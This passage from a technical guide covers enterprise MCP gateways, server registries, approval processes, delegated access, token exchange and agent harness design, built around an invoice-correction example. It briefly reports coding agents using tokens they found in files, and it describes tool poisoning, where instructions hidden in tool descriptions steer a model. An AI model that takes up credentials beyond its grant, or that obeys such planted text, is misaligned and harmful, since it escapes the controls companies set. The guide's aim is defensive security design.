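3. The team selects and approves the tools that the company wants to offer, such as `get_invoice` and `draft_invoice_correction`, and leaves out the rest.
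4. The team adds the login method, the owner and the access policy.
5. The approved tools go into one or more bundles, here the finance bundle.
6. The team watches traffic, delays, errors, refusals and cost.

A review can take place before the third step or after the fourth. SoftwareSeni, a consultancy, has combined the approval processes of Cloudflare, Pinterest and others into a sequence that starts with a written request. The requesting team states the server's purpose, source and version, what data it handles and why the business needs the server. The reviewer scans the code, checks the list of software components it depends on, locks the version that will run, and records the reasons for passing or failing the server. The reviewer also checks that the server has no more access than it needs and doesn't duplicate an existing one. The approved version runs in a test environment before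 production, and its inventory entry includes a date for the next review.

The access check is probably the most useful of these for the accounts server. If the server logs in to the accounts system as an administrator, a flaw in its code could let a caller change bank details even though no tool offers that. A login that can only read invoices and save drafts would prevent this.

Software can do part of the review. The AWS registry scans each server on registration, disables any with a serious problem and marks them as awaiting security review. A company can also connect its own approval system, which accepts or refuses an entry before the registry saves it. Every server that passes the scan becomes available without waiting for manual review. But the scanner looks for suspicious patterns in tool definitions, so it can't account for a company's own requirements, such as a finance director's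 rule that a second person must approve every changed invoice.

Opinions differ on how much human review to require. Cloudflare requires approval from its AI governance team before an employee builds a server. Sampath (2026), an engineer at Anthropic, writes in *Gateways Are All You Need* that reviewing every server as a separate project can leave a company with only a handful of usable tools, because teams with coding agents build servers faster than security staff can review them. He recommends that security staff approve the shared platform once and let teams build within it. A legal team, for example, would decide how its agent reviews contracts and when to involve a lawyer, while the platform handles logins, permissions and hosting. He reports that this approach has increased adoption but gives no figures.

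Approving the platform settles how a server checks logins and keeps records, but whether a given tool should exist is a separate decision. A sensible rule would let documentation searches and other harmless read-only tools go live after an automatic scan, and require human review only for tools that change records, expose sensitive data or come from outside the company. Snap has a similar rule for agents. A newly registered agent starts with read-only permissions, and both the agent's team and the tool's owner must approve before it can use a destructive tool.

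### What a registry is for

An agent or a gateway can rely on a registry, but not on a spreadsheet listing the same servers. At Pinterest, only registered servers count as approved for production, so the results of security, legal and AI reviews take effect through the registry. Its web page shows people each server's owner, support channel, security status, current condition and tools. sysdesign-wiki's *Building an MCP Ecosystem at Pinterest* (2026) also describes an interface for software, which lets an agent check that a server is approved and whether a particular user may use it before making a call.

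Both readers need information that the protocol doesn't provide. If the accounts server stops responding on a Friday evening, the analyst needs to know which team to contact, and the name of the developer who wrote it two years ago may not help. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that companies often build servers informally and hand them to operations staff with little documentation, so the knowledge of how they work is lost when the developer leaves. An organisation can guard against this with little effort by refusing to register any server that doesn't have a team, rather than a person, as its named owner.

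Large registries also need a way to distinguish good tools from bad ones. An analyst choosing between three tools called "invoice search", for example, would benefit more from a quality grade than from another description. Uber plans to add test results and reliability figures to its registry entries so that people and agents can compare servers. The travel company Expedia, which runs hundreds of servers, tools and skills, has already added quality grades to the AWS registry.

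### Servers from outside vendors

Uber puts outside servers through more stages of approval, scanning and checks than its own. In the talk transcribed as *How Uber Runs 60K AI Agents*, its speakers gave vendors' handling of data as a reason. Engineers can read and correct the code of the company's own servers, but when a vendor hosts the server, the company usually can't see the code, pin the version or know what happens to the data its agents send.

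Tool descriptions are a particular risk because the model reads them as part of its context. In *tool poisoning*, an attacker hides instructions in a description, for example to copy the contents of an invoice into an unrelated field. The user never sees the description, so she cannot notice the instructions. Docker's *The Next Security Frontier* cites research from Queen's University in Canada that found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of MCP servers and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. Docker sells products meant to address these risks, but the research came from outside the company.

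Staff can also install an outside server without asking anyone. One case in *Three Key Operational Patterns You Need to Prevent MCP Horror Stories* (Liu, 2026) begins when a hurried engineer finds a server through a web search, thinks it looks right, and installs it without review.

For the most sensitive systems, a company might do better to write its own small server in front of the vendor's API. It would then control the tool descriptions and the server version, although the vendor would still receive the data. Sierra's gateway is a lighter alternative that lets its engineers add missing tools to a vendor's server and remove or replace unsafe ones.

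### When an approved server changes

Approval applies to a server as it was on the day it was approved. A developer may later rename an input, add a tool that deletes records or rewrite a description. According to tianpan.co's *MCP Is the New Microservices* (2026), agents connected to the server don't receive an error when this happens but become less accurate, which is harder to notice than a crash. For example, if the accounts team changed the order-number field to exclude the prefix, an agent might keep including it.

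At Uber, the security scan that every edited definition has to pass serves as re-approval. This works because Uber stores the definitions itself.

When someone else runs the server, the gateway has to detect changes to the tool definitions. *MCP Gateways and Registries*, a developer course from learn-traeai.pages.dev, teaches a method that uses hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text changes the hash. On approval, the registry stores a hash of each tool's name, description and inputs. Whenever the gateway fetches the tool list, it recomputes the hashes and withholds any tool whose hash has changed until somebody has reviewed the new definition. In *The part of MCP nobody wants to own*, the pseudonymous blogger claudenews (2026) calls this a blunt instrument but prefers it to trusting the model to ignore a malicious description.

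Because the hash covers only a tool's definition, correcting a spelling mistake there will block the tool, but a vendor can rewrite the underlying code without changing the hash. A company can reduce unnecessary blocks by approving trivial edits automatically. To guard against unnoticed code changes, it also needs to pin the version of the code or, with a hosted server, rely on the contract and watch for unusual results.

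### Finding servers nobody approved

A registry lists only the servers that people register, so it can miss many of those in use. At MoonPay, a payments company with more than 30 million customers, the security team began by controlling AI use in the browser, but employees were connecting assistants directly to email, calendars and messaging systems through MCP. The team had no reliable inventory of these MCP servers and no record of what agents did through them. After the company approved a connector for one purpose, it often couldn't see how the connector was then used.

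The Agentic AI Foundation's *AI Governance in Regulated Industry* describes how MoonPay tested a product from the vendor Speakeasy for thirty days against success criteria written in advance, then introduced it across the company. Speakeasy's gateway manages connections to servers and blocks unapproved ones by default, and its software also records sessions in Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. MoonPay and Speakeasy recommend recording activity before blocking it, so that the company knows what legitimate use looks like. The system now covers more than 200 servers and 60,000 agent sessions. The account, which the two companies wrote together, doesn't report how many of the 200 servers were unapproved at the start or whether any had caused harm. Fuller policies for detecting and responding to incidents were still to come.

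Cloudflare looks for unapproved MCP servers in its employees' network traffic. Its software searches for the addresses of known servers, any address beginning with "mcp.", and typical paths such as `/mcp`. To find servers at unusual addresses, it also searches the contents of messages for phrases used in MCP requests, such as `"method": "tools/call"`. Administrators can then log, redirect or block the traffic. The July 2026 version of the protocol removed the handshake, so searches for handshake messages will find only older clients. That version also repeats the message type in a header, which the software can search for as well.

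Each method finds some servers and misses others:

| Method | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and paths in network traffic | Known remote servers | Remote servers at unusual addresses; local servers |
| Contents of network traffic | Remote servers at any address | Traffic the company can't decrypt; local servers |
| Records of agent sessions | Any server used from a monitored harness | Servers used from other harnesses |
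| Agents' settings files on company computers | Local and remote servers that staff have set up | Personal computers; servers set up inside a hosted assistant |

A company that finds an unapproved server should ask why employees installed it before blocking it. If six analysts have installed the same spreadsheet server, they probably need a tool that the finance bundle lacks. Blocking the server without offering a replacement would encourage them to find another unapproved one.

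### What a gateway can't see

A local tool server runs on the employee's computer and exchanges messages with the harness there. Those messages never cross the network, so neither the gateway nor a network scan will detect them. Cloudflare considers local servers a security liability, because each employee chooses which software to run and when to update it, and runs its own servers centrally instead. The AWS registry can list a local server with instructions for starting it, which helps staff find an approved version, but the calls still happen on their machines. Where a service needed a local server, Sierra ran that server beside the gateway so that calls still passed through the usual checks.

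An agent with an API key can bypass MCP by writing a short script that sends a request directly to the accounts system. The traffic looks like any other program's. Companies sometimes allow this deliberately. Sierra, for example, lets its agents use the command-line tools for Amazon's cloud and GitHub outside the gateway.

The best place to block calls that bypass the gateway is the system that receives them. In Sampath's design, internal tool servers accept the gateway as their trusted endpoint. If the accounts system also refuses agents' requests from anywhere else, a script on a laptop can't call it directly. This is harder to enforce with outside services that let each employee create a personal key, unless administrators can turn those keys off.

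### The case against a single gateway

Critics of gateways say that a fault in the gateway stops every agent if all calls pass through it. Security Boulevard's *Why MCP Gateways are a Bad Idea (and What to Do Instead)* (2026) makes this objection and adds that the gateway becomes a network bottleneck. It recommends *hooks* instead, which are small checks that run inside the harness before each tool call. If a hook fails, it can refuse one risky call while the agent continues its other work.

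A gateway usually adds little delay to a call compared with the time a model takes to produce it. Companies can keep the gateway running as they do other central services, by running several copies in different data centres. This has become easier since July 2026, because any copy can now handle any MCP request. However, copies don't protect against a bad configuration change that reaches all of them at once. A company should therefore test how its staff would work without the gateway, especially the engineers who would use agents to repair it.

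The credentials a gateway holds are a more serious concern. mcpblog-dev.pages.dev (2026), which otherwise defends gateways, concedes that one with the keys to dozens of systems is an extremely attractive target. The gateway software can also have flaws. The Agent Security Index's *17 MCP gateways and scanners* lists a high-severity vulnerability in versions 0.21.0 to 0.42.1 of Docker's MCP Gateway that could let a malicious software package run code on the host machine.

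But without a gateway, the keys sit in settings files on hundreds of laptops, where nobody can replace them all quickly. Snap's design partly avoids both problems. It keeps credentials for outside services in a separate system that its security team owns, and neither the gateway nor the tool servers store them. An intruder in the gateway might still misuse calls during the break-in, but couldn't copy a store of credentials to use later. Snap also had a practical motive, since the separate system already existed and renewed credentials.

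Most large companies already own API gateways, which check logins, direct requests and limit traffic between programs, so finance directors may object to paying for similar infrastructure again. Baberwal (2026), in *API Gateways, AI Gateways, and MCP Gateways*, fears that companies will build separate infrastructure for agents and repeat the fragmentation of the API era. In a 2025 survey that Baberwal cites, 34% of API teams couldn't find APIs that already existed. A second catalogue would make this problem worse if nobody maintained it.

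A company's existing API gateway can block calls to `draft_invoice_correction` without supporting MCP, because the tool's name now appears in a header. It would still need new software to combine tool lists, hide tools from particular users and watch for changed descriptions. Traefik's *Best MCP Gateways 2026* (2026) promotes the vendor's own product as one gateway for API, model and MCP traffic. Companies that want to keep their current gateway can use the AWS registry without the AWS gateway. Before buying a separate gateway, a company should check whether its current supplier has added these functions.

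A central gateway can slow down people as well as computers. At Sierra, two engineers first built the gateway for everyone, so decisions on permissions, audit and legal review were made only once, but the engineers could not keep up with requests for new connections. They made the people who understood each system responsible for its connection, and nearly two-thirds of the changes to the gateway's code now come from people other than the two engineers. Sierra reports that 89% of its employees use the gateway, for 45 services. DoorDash's self-service registration has the same purpose. Both companies keep the rules central but spread out the work of adding and maintaining tools.

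A very large company may want to split its registry between divisions too. With *federation*, each division runs its own registry and shares some or all of its entries with the others. The AWS version labels each shared entry with its source and makes it read-only elsewhere, so the finance division's accounts server has one owner even if five divisions list it. If the company disconnects a registry that AWS hosts, that registry's entries disappear from the others. Federation makes sense when divisions have separate security teams or legal duties. Otherwise, it mostly adds places where an entry can be out of date.

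Unlike any of these arrangements, a hook in the harness can compare a tool call with the user's request. A gateway receives tool calls but usually not the conversation that led to them. When the agent tries to change an invoice, the gateway can check that the analyst is allowed to do so, but it can't detect that she asked only for an explanation of the rejection. Sierra's check against mixing two customers' data shows that a gateway can take some account of a session's history, but it still can't determine what the user wanted.

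Hooks depend on the harness, though. An employee who can edit a coding agent's settings can remove its hooks, and a harness the company doesn't monitor may never have had any. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* (2026) recommends enforcing each rule at the earliest point the company can trust. For the finance analyst, whose harness runs on the company's servers, that point could be a hook. For an engineer with full control of a laptop, it is the gateway, and for an agent that bypasses the gateway, it is the accounts system.

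## Deciding whose authority an agent acts under

Before the gateway forwards a call to `draft_invoice_correction`, it checks whether this analyst may call this tool through this agent. The company has to write the rules for that check. It also has to choose whose identity the call carries to the accounts system, because that system applies its own permissions to whichever identity it receives.

### Roles and circumstances

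Most large companies already manage staff permissions with *role-based access control*, which David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn set out in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992). Both worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many systems at the time let the owner of a file decide who could open it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn objected that employees seldom own the records they work with, so the organisation should decide. Their model has three rules:

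1. A user can carry out a transaction only through a role.
2. The organisation must have authorised the user for that role.
3. The organisation must have authorised the role for that transaction.

A company can give the role "finance analyst" the right to read invoices and draft corrections. When somebody joins the team, an administrator adds her to the role instead of granting each permission separately. If she later moves to marketing, the administrator can revoke all of those permissions by removing her from the role.

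Ravi Sandhu and three colleagues extended the model in *Role-Based Access Control Models* (1996) by adding constraints, which can stop one person from both drafting and approving a payment, and *sessions*, in which a user activates only some of her roles. Sessions suit agents well. An analyst who also administers the expenses system could start her agent with only the analyst role active, so a mistake by the agent couldn't change the expenses settings.

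Roles work less well when a permission depends on circumstances. Suppose analysts may correct invoices of up to €10,000, and only from a company laptop. With 20 job roles, two types of device and three bands of invoice value, the company could need 20 × 2 × 3 = 120 roles. *Attribute-based access control*, the subject of a 2014 NIST guide, instead evaluates a rule at each request, using attributes of the user, the record, the action and the environment. For example, Cloudflare says its login service can check an employee's location, network address and device certificate as well as her identity.

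The drawback is that an auditor can no longer get a simple list of who can change invoices, because the answer depends on conditions. A company can keep most of the simplicity by using roles for the access people's jobs require and adding attributes only for a few circumstances, such as the device and the amount.

### The confused deputy

Setting permissions for people isn't enough once programs act for them. Norm Hardy described the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing file. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the compiler overwrote it.

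The compiler was a *confused deputy*, a program with broad powers that is induced to use them by someone who lacks them. It acted partly under its own authority and partly for the user, and the operating system couldn't tell the two apart when it checked the write.

An agent with a powerful login is in the same position, and it accepts requests in ordinary language. A warehouse employee who can't open the accounts system might ask the finance agent what a competitor of his brother's firm charges. He may mean no harm and may not know that he lacks permission.

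Organisations commonly create this problem by having every user of an agent share one *service account*, a non-personal identity used by an automated process. Gurnani's *Multi-User MCP in Production* describes what happens when a company connects its ticket system and messaging service this way. Agents can read channels that the engineer using them hasn't joined, and comments appear under the account's name instead of the engineer's. No error message appears, because each service is correctly applying the permissions of the account it was given.

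### Calculating what an agent may do

The remedy is to limit each call to the agent's *effective permission*. Under *delegated access*, where an agent acts with permissions derived from a particular person's, this covers only actions that the user may take, the company has approved the agent for, and the setting allows. DoorDash's gateway checks all three conditions.

In the invoice example, let *U* be the analyst's permissions, *A* the agent's and *S* those of the setting, here a company laptop:

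```
U = {read invoice, read order, draft correction, export ledger}
A = {read invoice, read order, draft correction, approve correction}
S = {read invoice, read order, draft correction, approve correction}

U ∩ A ∩ S = {read invoice, read order, draft correction}
```

The analyst can export the ledger by hand, but not through this agent. The agent can approve corrections for finance managers, who also use it, but not for her. If she opens the same agent on her own phone, where the company allows only reading, both *S* and the result shrink to {read invoice, read order}. A warehouse employee whose only permission is {read order} can do only that, whichever device he uses.

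Now suppose that the agent uses one shared account with these permissions:

```
P = {read invoice, read order, draft correction, approve correction,
     export ledger, change bank details}
```

If nobody checks the user's own permissions, *P* takes the place of *U*:

```
P ∩ A ∩ S = {read invoice, read order, draft correction, approve correction}
```

The analyst can now approve the correction she has just drafted. The warehouse employee, who was permitted only one operation, can now perform four, including changing and approving invoices. The agent's tool list still prevents access to bank details, but an agent with a shell could perform all six operations if it found the account's password.

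A gateway can use a shared account safely if it applies *U* itself before adding the credential. This permits the same three operations as delegated access. However, the accounts system no longer provides a second check if the gateway's rules are wrong, and its records show only the shared account. An auditor would have to match those records against the gateway's log to identify the analyst.

The calculation also treats each operation separately. Several permitted calls can still do harm in combination, which a later section covers.

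### How permissions become too broad

Each of these sets can be larger than it needs to be. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found a similar problem in phone apps in *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011). They built a program to identify the protected functions that each of 940 apps called, then compared these with the permissions the app requested. About a third of the apps requested more permissions than they used. The researchers found evidence that developers were trying to request as few as possible but sometimes failed because the documentation was poor.

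Inside companies the gap can be much wider. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held in cloud systems. Microsoft sells software for managing such permissions, and neither study examined AI agents. But tool server developers face the same difficulty as phone app developers. If the accounts system's documentation doesn't state which permission a draft correction needs, an administrator login is the quickest way to make the tool work.

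A company can reduce such access by comparing each agent's permissions with the calls in its log and removing the permissions it hasn't used. The comparison has to cover a long enough period, because an agent that helps close the annual accounts may use some permissions only once a year.

### DoorDash's four kinds of credential

An approved call still needs a credential that the receiving system accepts. Kodwani and Vlasov describe four kinds at DoorDash, and the table adds the situation each one suits best.

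| Credential | Who holds it | What the gateway does | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal service identity | DoorDash's infrastructure | Passes the caller's verified identity to the internal service | In-house systems that trust the gateway and can apply the caller's permissions |
| Gateway-held token | The gateway's secret storage | Adds a shared token for the vendor or service | Tools that give everyone the same data, such as a public documentation search |
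| Per-user grant | An encrypted store with a separate grant for each user | Adds the user's own token and renews it | Reading or changing a person's data in an outside service |
| Service principal | A non-personal team identity that the gateway manages | Creates or obtains a short-lived credential | Automated work that belongs to a team |

The internal service identity is the best choice for the invoice correction if the accounts system can accept it, because the system can then apply the analyst's own permissions and record her name. A token held by the gateway would recreate the shared account.

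The per-user grant uses *OAuth*, a standard that lets people give one application access to their account in another without sharing their password. Suppose the analyst asks her agent to find the supplier's explanation in her email. After she connects her account through the prompt described in the previous section, the email provider issues an *access token*, which permits calls for a limited time, and a *refresh token*, which can obtain new access tokens. The gateway encrypts and stores both, adds the access token to the call, and renews it when needed without asking her again.

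DoorDash ties each grant to one combination of agent, user and server. The analyst's invoice agent can therefore read her email without her coding agent gaining the same access, and the company can withdraw one grant without withdrawing the others. However, she may have to connect the same service more than once.

A company can also avoid storing users' tokens. In the open-source Envoy AI Gateway, which Gurnani describes, the harness sends the user's credential with each request. The gateway forwards it only to servers that an administrator has listed, so it can send the analyst's token to a ticket system but not to a weather service connected to the same gateway. Gurnani prefers this method for short-lived company tokens and a central store for long-lived tokens from outside services. A long-lived token in a harness's settings is particularly risky if the agent has a shell, because Sierra's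 coding agents used tokens they found in files.

### Pinterest's two layers

Pinterest checks the identity of both the employee and the program making a call. Almost every call carries both identities, according to Wang, an engineer on the company's agent team. The employee's identity is in a signed token they receive when they log in to an approved harness, such as the internal chat assistant. The program's identity comes from Pinterest's internal network, where each service can prove its identity with a cryptographic certificate.

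Suppose an employee asks the chat assistant for revenue figures. The request passes these checks:

1. A network proxy verifies her token's signature and expiry date, and reads her name and groups from it.
2. The proxy applies broad rules about which programs may reach which servers. The live chat assistant may reach the business-data server, for instance, but not experimental servers.
3. The data server checks that she belongs to an approved business group before it opens a session. Pinterest sets the list of groups when it first reviews the server.
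4. The revenue tool applies its own policy, which admits only advertising engineers.

ByteByteGo uses "two layers" for the proxy's checks and the server's, while Wang uses the term for the two identities. Under either meaning, the checks complement each other. For example, if somebody copied an employee's token into a script, the proxy could refuse the script even though the token was valid. The third check also lets Pinterest add a sensitive server to a chat assistant that most employees use, without giving them all access to the server's data.

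Some servers require an employee's token even to list their tools, so that the log links all activity to a person. Pinterest accepts the program's identity alone for low-risk reading with no user involved.

Pinterest reuses the login employees already have, so they never see a consent screen for individual servers. ByteByteGo points out that this works because Pinterest controls the harness, the network and the servers. An outside vendor's server wouldn't normally accept Pinterest's tokens.

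### Exchanging one token for another

A token made for one system shouldn't open another. If the accounts server received the same token that the analyst uses for the gateway, anybody who broke into the accounts server could use it to call every tool she has. *Token exchange* avoids this by replacing her token with a narrower one before each system receives it. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the standard method, also known as RFC 8693. Applied to the invoice, it works as follows:

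1. The analyst logs in, and her harness obtains a token that identifies her to the gateway.
2. When the agent calls the accounts tool, the gateway sends the company's authorisation server two tokens. The *subject token* identifies the analyst, and the *actor token* identifies the agent.
3. The gateway also names the target system and the *scopes* it wants, which are named permissions such as `invoices.draft`.
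4. The authorisation server verifies both tokens and checks whether this agent may act for this analyst.
5. It issues a new token for the accounts system alone, usually with a short life. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts sixty seconds.
6. The accounts system checks the new token and carries out the operation.

The main contents of the new token could look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "analyst@example.com",
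  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "https://accounts.example.com",
  "scope": "invoices.read invoices.draft"
}
```

The `sub` field names the person whose rights apply, and `act` names the agent using them. Jones and colleagues call this *delegation*. If the gateway sent only the analyst's token, the accounts system would receive a token naming only her, as if she had made the change herself. That would be *impersonation*, which is easier to introduce because the receiving system needs no changes. But an auditor couldn't tell her own corrections from the agent's, so delegation is the better choice for any tool that changes records.

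The standard defines how to request a token and leaves the policy to the company. It does not require an authorisation server to compute the intersection of the user's and the agent's permissions.

### The enterprise extension to MCP

Inside one company, a single authorisation server can issue all of these tokens. An outside service runs its own, which is why employees normally have to approve each connection by hand. MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension combines token exchange with the company login that the outside service already accepts. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* sets out the sequence, which would work like this if the analyst's agent needed the company's project tracker:

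1. The analyst logs in to her harness through the company's identity provider, and the harness keeps the signed proof of her identity.
2. The harness sends this proof to the identity provider and asks for access to the tracker's tool server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, including her groups and role. If she qualifies, it returns a short-lived signed grant.
4. The harness presents the grant to the tracker's own authorisation server, which verifies it and issues an access token.
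5. The harness uses the access token to call the tracker's tools.

The analyst doesn't choose an account, so she can't connect her personal one by mistake. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes the grant as a statement that this user may reach this server through this client. The tracker's vendor keeps some control because, in the fourth step, its authorisation server can refuse the grant or allow fewer scopes than the company requested.

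The maintainers declared the extension stable in June 2026. According to Model Context Protocol, Okta was the first identity provider to support it. The first clients were Anthropic's Claude products and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, and the first servers included those of Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Linear. A company that uses other providers or vendors needs to check that they support the extension before planning around it.

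The extension identifies the user and the client application, but not necessarily the agent. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the underlying specification, permits an actor token but sets no rules for processing one. If the analyst runs an invoice agent and a travel agent in the same harness, both may appear to the tracker as the same client. The extension therefore covers *U* and part of *S* in the earlier calculation. The company still has to apply *A*, for example at the gateway, or every agent in that harness could use all the servers its user can reach.

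### Work on standards for agent identity

Standards bodies are still defining what an agent's identity should contain. In February 2026, NIST asked companies in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) whether an agent should have a fixed identity or a new one for each task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. The document is a draft project proposal and sets no requirements. It received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a conference session scheduled for 10 November on the next steps.

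The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. The paper concluded that existing standards can handle an agent that uses tools within one organisation, but are inadequate for agents that cross organisational boundaries, run for long periods without a user or delegate work to other agents.

Identity providers have started to sell parts of a solution. In May 2025, Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own entries in a company's staff directory. Okta's Cross App Access provides the login exchange behind the MCP extension. DoorDash plans to give every agent a cryptographic identity and issue short-lived credentials, each valid for one combination of user, agent, task and tool, so that its records show both the person and the agent.

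A company can give each agent a distinct name in its registry and include that name in every log entry without waiting for these standards. The format may change later, but if all the agents share one identity now, the company will have no way to tell which agent took which past action.

### Agents that run without a user

Suppose the finance team wants an agent to examine rejected invoices at 3 a.m. every night. Nobody is there to log in or approve a consent screen. The simplest solution is to store the token of the analyst who wrote the schedule, but the agent then has all her permissions when she isn't there to supervise it, and it stops working when she leaves the organisation.

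As a rule of thumb, Sierra runs interactive work as the user, and scheduled or shared work under a service account with only the permissions it needs. To support this, its engineers replaced the "user" in the gateway's software with a "principal", which can be a person or a service account, according to persistent.info. Service accounts therefore get the same auditing and debugging as staff. Sierra also requires anyone who writes an automation that reads customer data to declare in advance which customers' data and which tools it will use.

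For the nightly agent, the service account might have permission to read invoices, read orders and draft corrections. A finance manager would approve the drafts in the morning under her own identity. Pinterest is stricter and allows calls without a human identity only for low-risk reading. Under its approach, the agent could report the problems but not draft corrections.

An agent running under a service account can still become a confused deputy through the people who edit its instructions. If a trainee can't read invoices but can change the nightly agent's prompt, he can tell the agent to send him a list of them. The company should therefore require anyone who edits a scheduled agent to already hold its service account's permissions, or to get approval from somebody who does.

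### Agents with several readers

When an analyst asks the agent a question in a team's chat channel, everyone in the channel can read the answer. If the agent uses the analyst's permissions, it may post a supplier's bank details to forty colleagues, half of whom couldn't open the record.

The strict solution is to intersect the permissions of all the readers. Consider a channel with three members:

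```
analyst    = {invoice status, invoice amount, bank details}
buyer      = {invoice status, invoice amount}
contractor = {invoice status}

analyst ∩ buyer ∩ contractor = {invoice status}
```

The agent can safely post only the status. This protects the data, but a single contractor in the channel can make the agent almost useless to everybody else, and what the agent can post changes whenever somebody joins. A new member may also be able to read messages the agent posted before they joined.

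In a more practical design, the agent posts what everybody may see and sends the rest privately to the person who asked. A company can also give the channel fixed permissions instead of recalculating them from its members. Pinterest limits some tools by channel. For example, its tools for debugging data-processing jobs appear only in the relevant support channels. ByteByteGo presents this mainly as a way to keep tools relevant. The restriction would protect confidential data only if the company also controlled who could join the channels.

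An agent's memory can also expose data to the wrong user. If the agent saves the bank details after answering the analyst and uses them a week later to answer the buyer, it bypasses the accounts system's permissions without calling that system again. Saved results need the same access rules as the records they came from, or separate storage for each user.

### Chains of agents

Agents can also pass work to each other. Suppose the analyst's finance agent asks a procurement agent to deal with the closed order. The analyst may replace orders, and so may the procurement agent, but the company hasn't approved the finance agent to do so:

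```
analyst           = {read order, replace order, draft correction}
finance agent     = {read order, draft correction}
procurement agent = {read order, replace order}
```

Token exchange can record the chain by nesting one `act` field inside another. The final token would name the analyst as the subject, the procurement agent as the current actor and the finance agent as an earlier one. But under the rules that Jones and colleagues set, the receiving system must ignore earlier actors when it decides on access. The procurement system therefore checks only whether the analyst and the procurement agent may replace the order, and both may. As a result, the finance agent gets the order replaced through the procurement agent, even though the company withheld that operation from it.

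To prevent this, the authorisation server has to narrow the permissions at each exchange. It would allow the procurement agent to do no more than the finance agent may do for the analyst, leaving {read order}. A company may find this too strict, because agents usually call a specialist agent to do things they can't do themselves. The procurement agent could then ask the analyst to confirm the replacement, which would give it a new authorisation directly from her.

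Delegation chains that cross company boundaries are harder to handle because each company has to interpret the other's tokens. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that current specifications lack a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. His draft proposes one, but it is an individual submission and not a standard.

### When staff change role or leave

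Disabling a departing employee's login stops her from starting new sessions but doesn't necessarily stop her agents. Under the token-exchange standard, each exchange is a one-time event, and cancelling the original token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens that came from it.

The delay depends on how long those tokens last. New grants stop as soon as a company withdraws access at its identity provider, but tokens already issued can still work, so MCP's documentation overstates the effect when it says the change is immediate across all clients. In a sample response in the specification by Parecki and colleagues, the access token lasts 24 hours. If the analyst's harness obtains such a token at 9:00 and the company disables her account at 9:05, a server that checks only the token's signature and expiry date will accept it until 9:00 the next morning. A harness may also present an unexpired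 grant again to obtain another token.

Tokens that expire after sixty seconds would almost remove the delay but would require many more requests to the authorisation server. For tools that change records, tokens that last a few minutes are a reasonable compromise. Servers can also check with the authorisation server that a token is still valid, or receive notices of disabled accounts through the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals standard, if both sides support it.

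Tokens are only part of what an employee leaves behind:

| What remains | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Refresh tokens stored in the gateway | Delete all of her grants |
| Personal keys that she created in outside services | Revoke them in each service |
| Scheduled agents that use her identity | Stop them, or move them to a service account |
| Service accounts that she owned | Assign a new owner |
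| Shared passwords that she could read | Replace them |

A central store makes the first task easy, which is one reason DoorDash keeps credentials in the gateway. Personal keys are the hardest to find because the company may have no list of them.

An employee's change of role can cause more trouble than a departure, because her login stays active and nothing prompts anyone to check her agents. An analyst who moves to marketing may still have a nightly agent that reads invoices under her name. Sierra gives this as one reason to use service accounts, since an automation tied to a person can "quietly keep running with one person's broad access".

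Her interactive agents can also keep old permissions for a while. At Pinterest, the employee's token contains her groups, so a server that relies on it will keep using her old groups until the token expires. A server could look up her groups at each call instead, but it would then depend on the staff directory being available. A sensible compromise is to rely on the token for ordinary reading and look up her current groups before any call that changes a record.

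## Offering harnesses at different access levels

The analyst can't use her permissions until she has a harness. An engineer can install Claude Code and connect it to the gateway herself, but many employees can't. Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, had persuaded 99% of its staff to adopt AI tools. According to Ramp (2026), most of them got stuck on terminal windows and MCP settings, and the few who persisted ended up with very different setups and no way to share what they had learned.

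A platform team can solve this by supplying ready-made harnesses. Different users need different ones, because a harness for testing code on a disposable machine doesn't suit an analyst who works on live invoices. The team can therefore offer several *access levels*, each a defined combination of harness, tools, permitted actions and human approval.

### The parts of a harness

A platform team can supply, replace or lock eight parts of a harness separately:

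| Part | What it determines | Who should be able to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Quality, speed and price | The user, from an approved list |
| Instructions | How the agent approaches its work | The user's team |
| Skills | Written procedures for particular tasks, which the agent loads when it needs them | Any team, after a review |
| Tool bundle | Which systems the agent can reach | The team can remove tools; the system's owner must agree to additions |
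| Memory | What the agent keeps between sessions | The user can read and delete it; the platform team decides where to store it and who else has access |
| Execution environment | Where commands and code run | The platform team |
| Approval rules | Which actions wait for a person | The team can add approvals; only the platform team can remove them |
| User interface | Where people start and follow the work | Any team |

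Teams can change the parts of a harness that affect how well the agent works, while the platform team controls those that limit the harm it can do. Teams control the instructions, even though people often write safety rules in them. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock that Cloudflare published, argues that a prompt can shape an agent's behaviour but can't enforce a limit, because an attacker can influence the model through the text it reads. If the finance team deletes "never change bank details" from its instructions, the risk should hardly change, because none of its agent's tools can change them.

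Skills are harder to classify. They are mostly text, but they can tell the agent to run a script, and a bad skill affects everyone who installs it. Ramp's staff have shared more than 350 skills through an internal marketplace, which keeps every version and requires review, as with code. Uber runs automated checks on new skills and installs a default set for each job role, according to AI Engineer, so employees don't have to know which skills exist.

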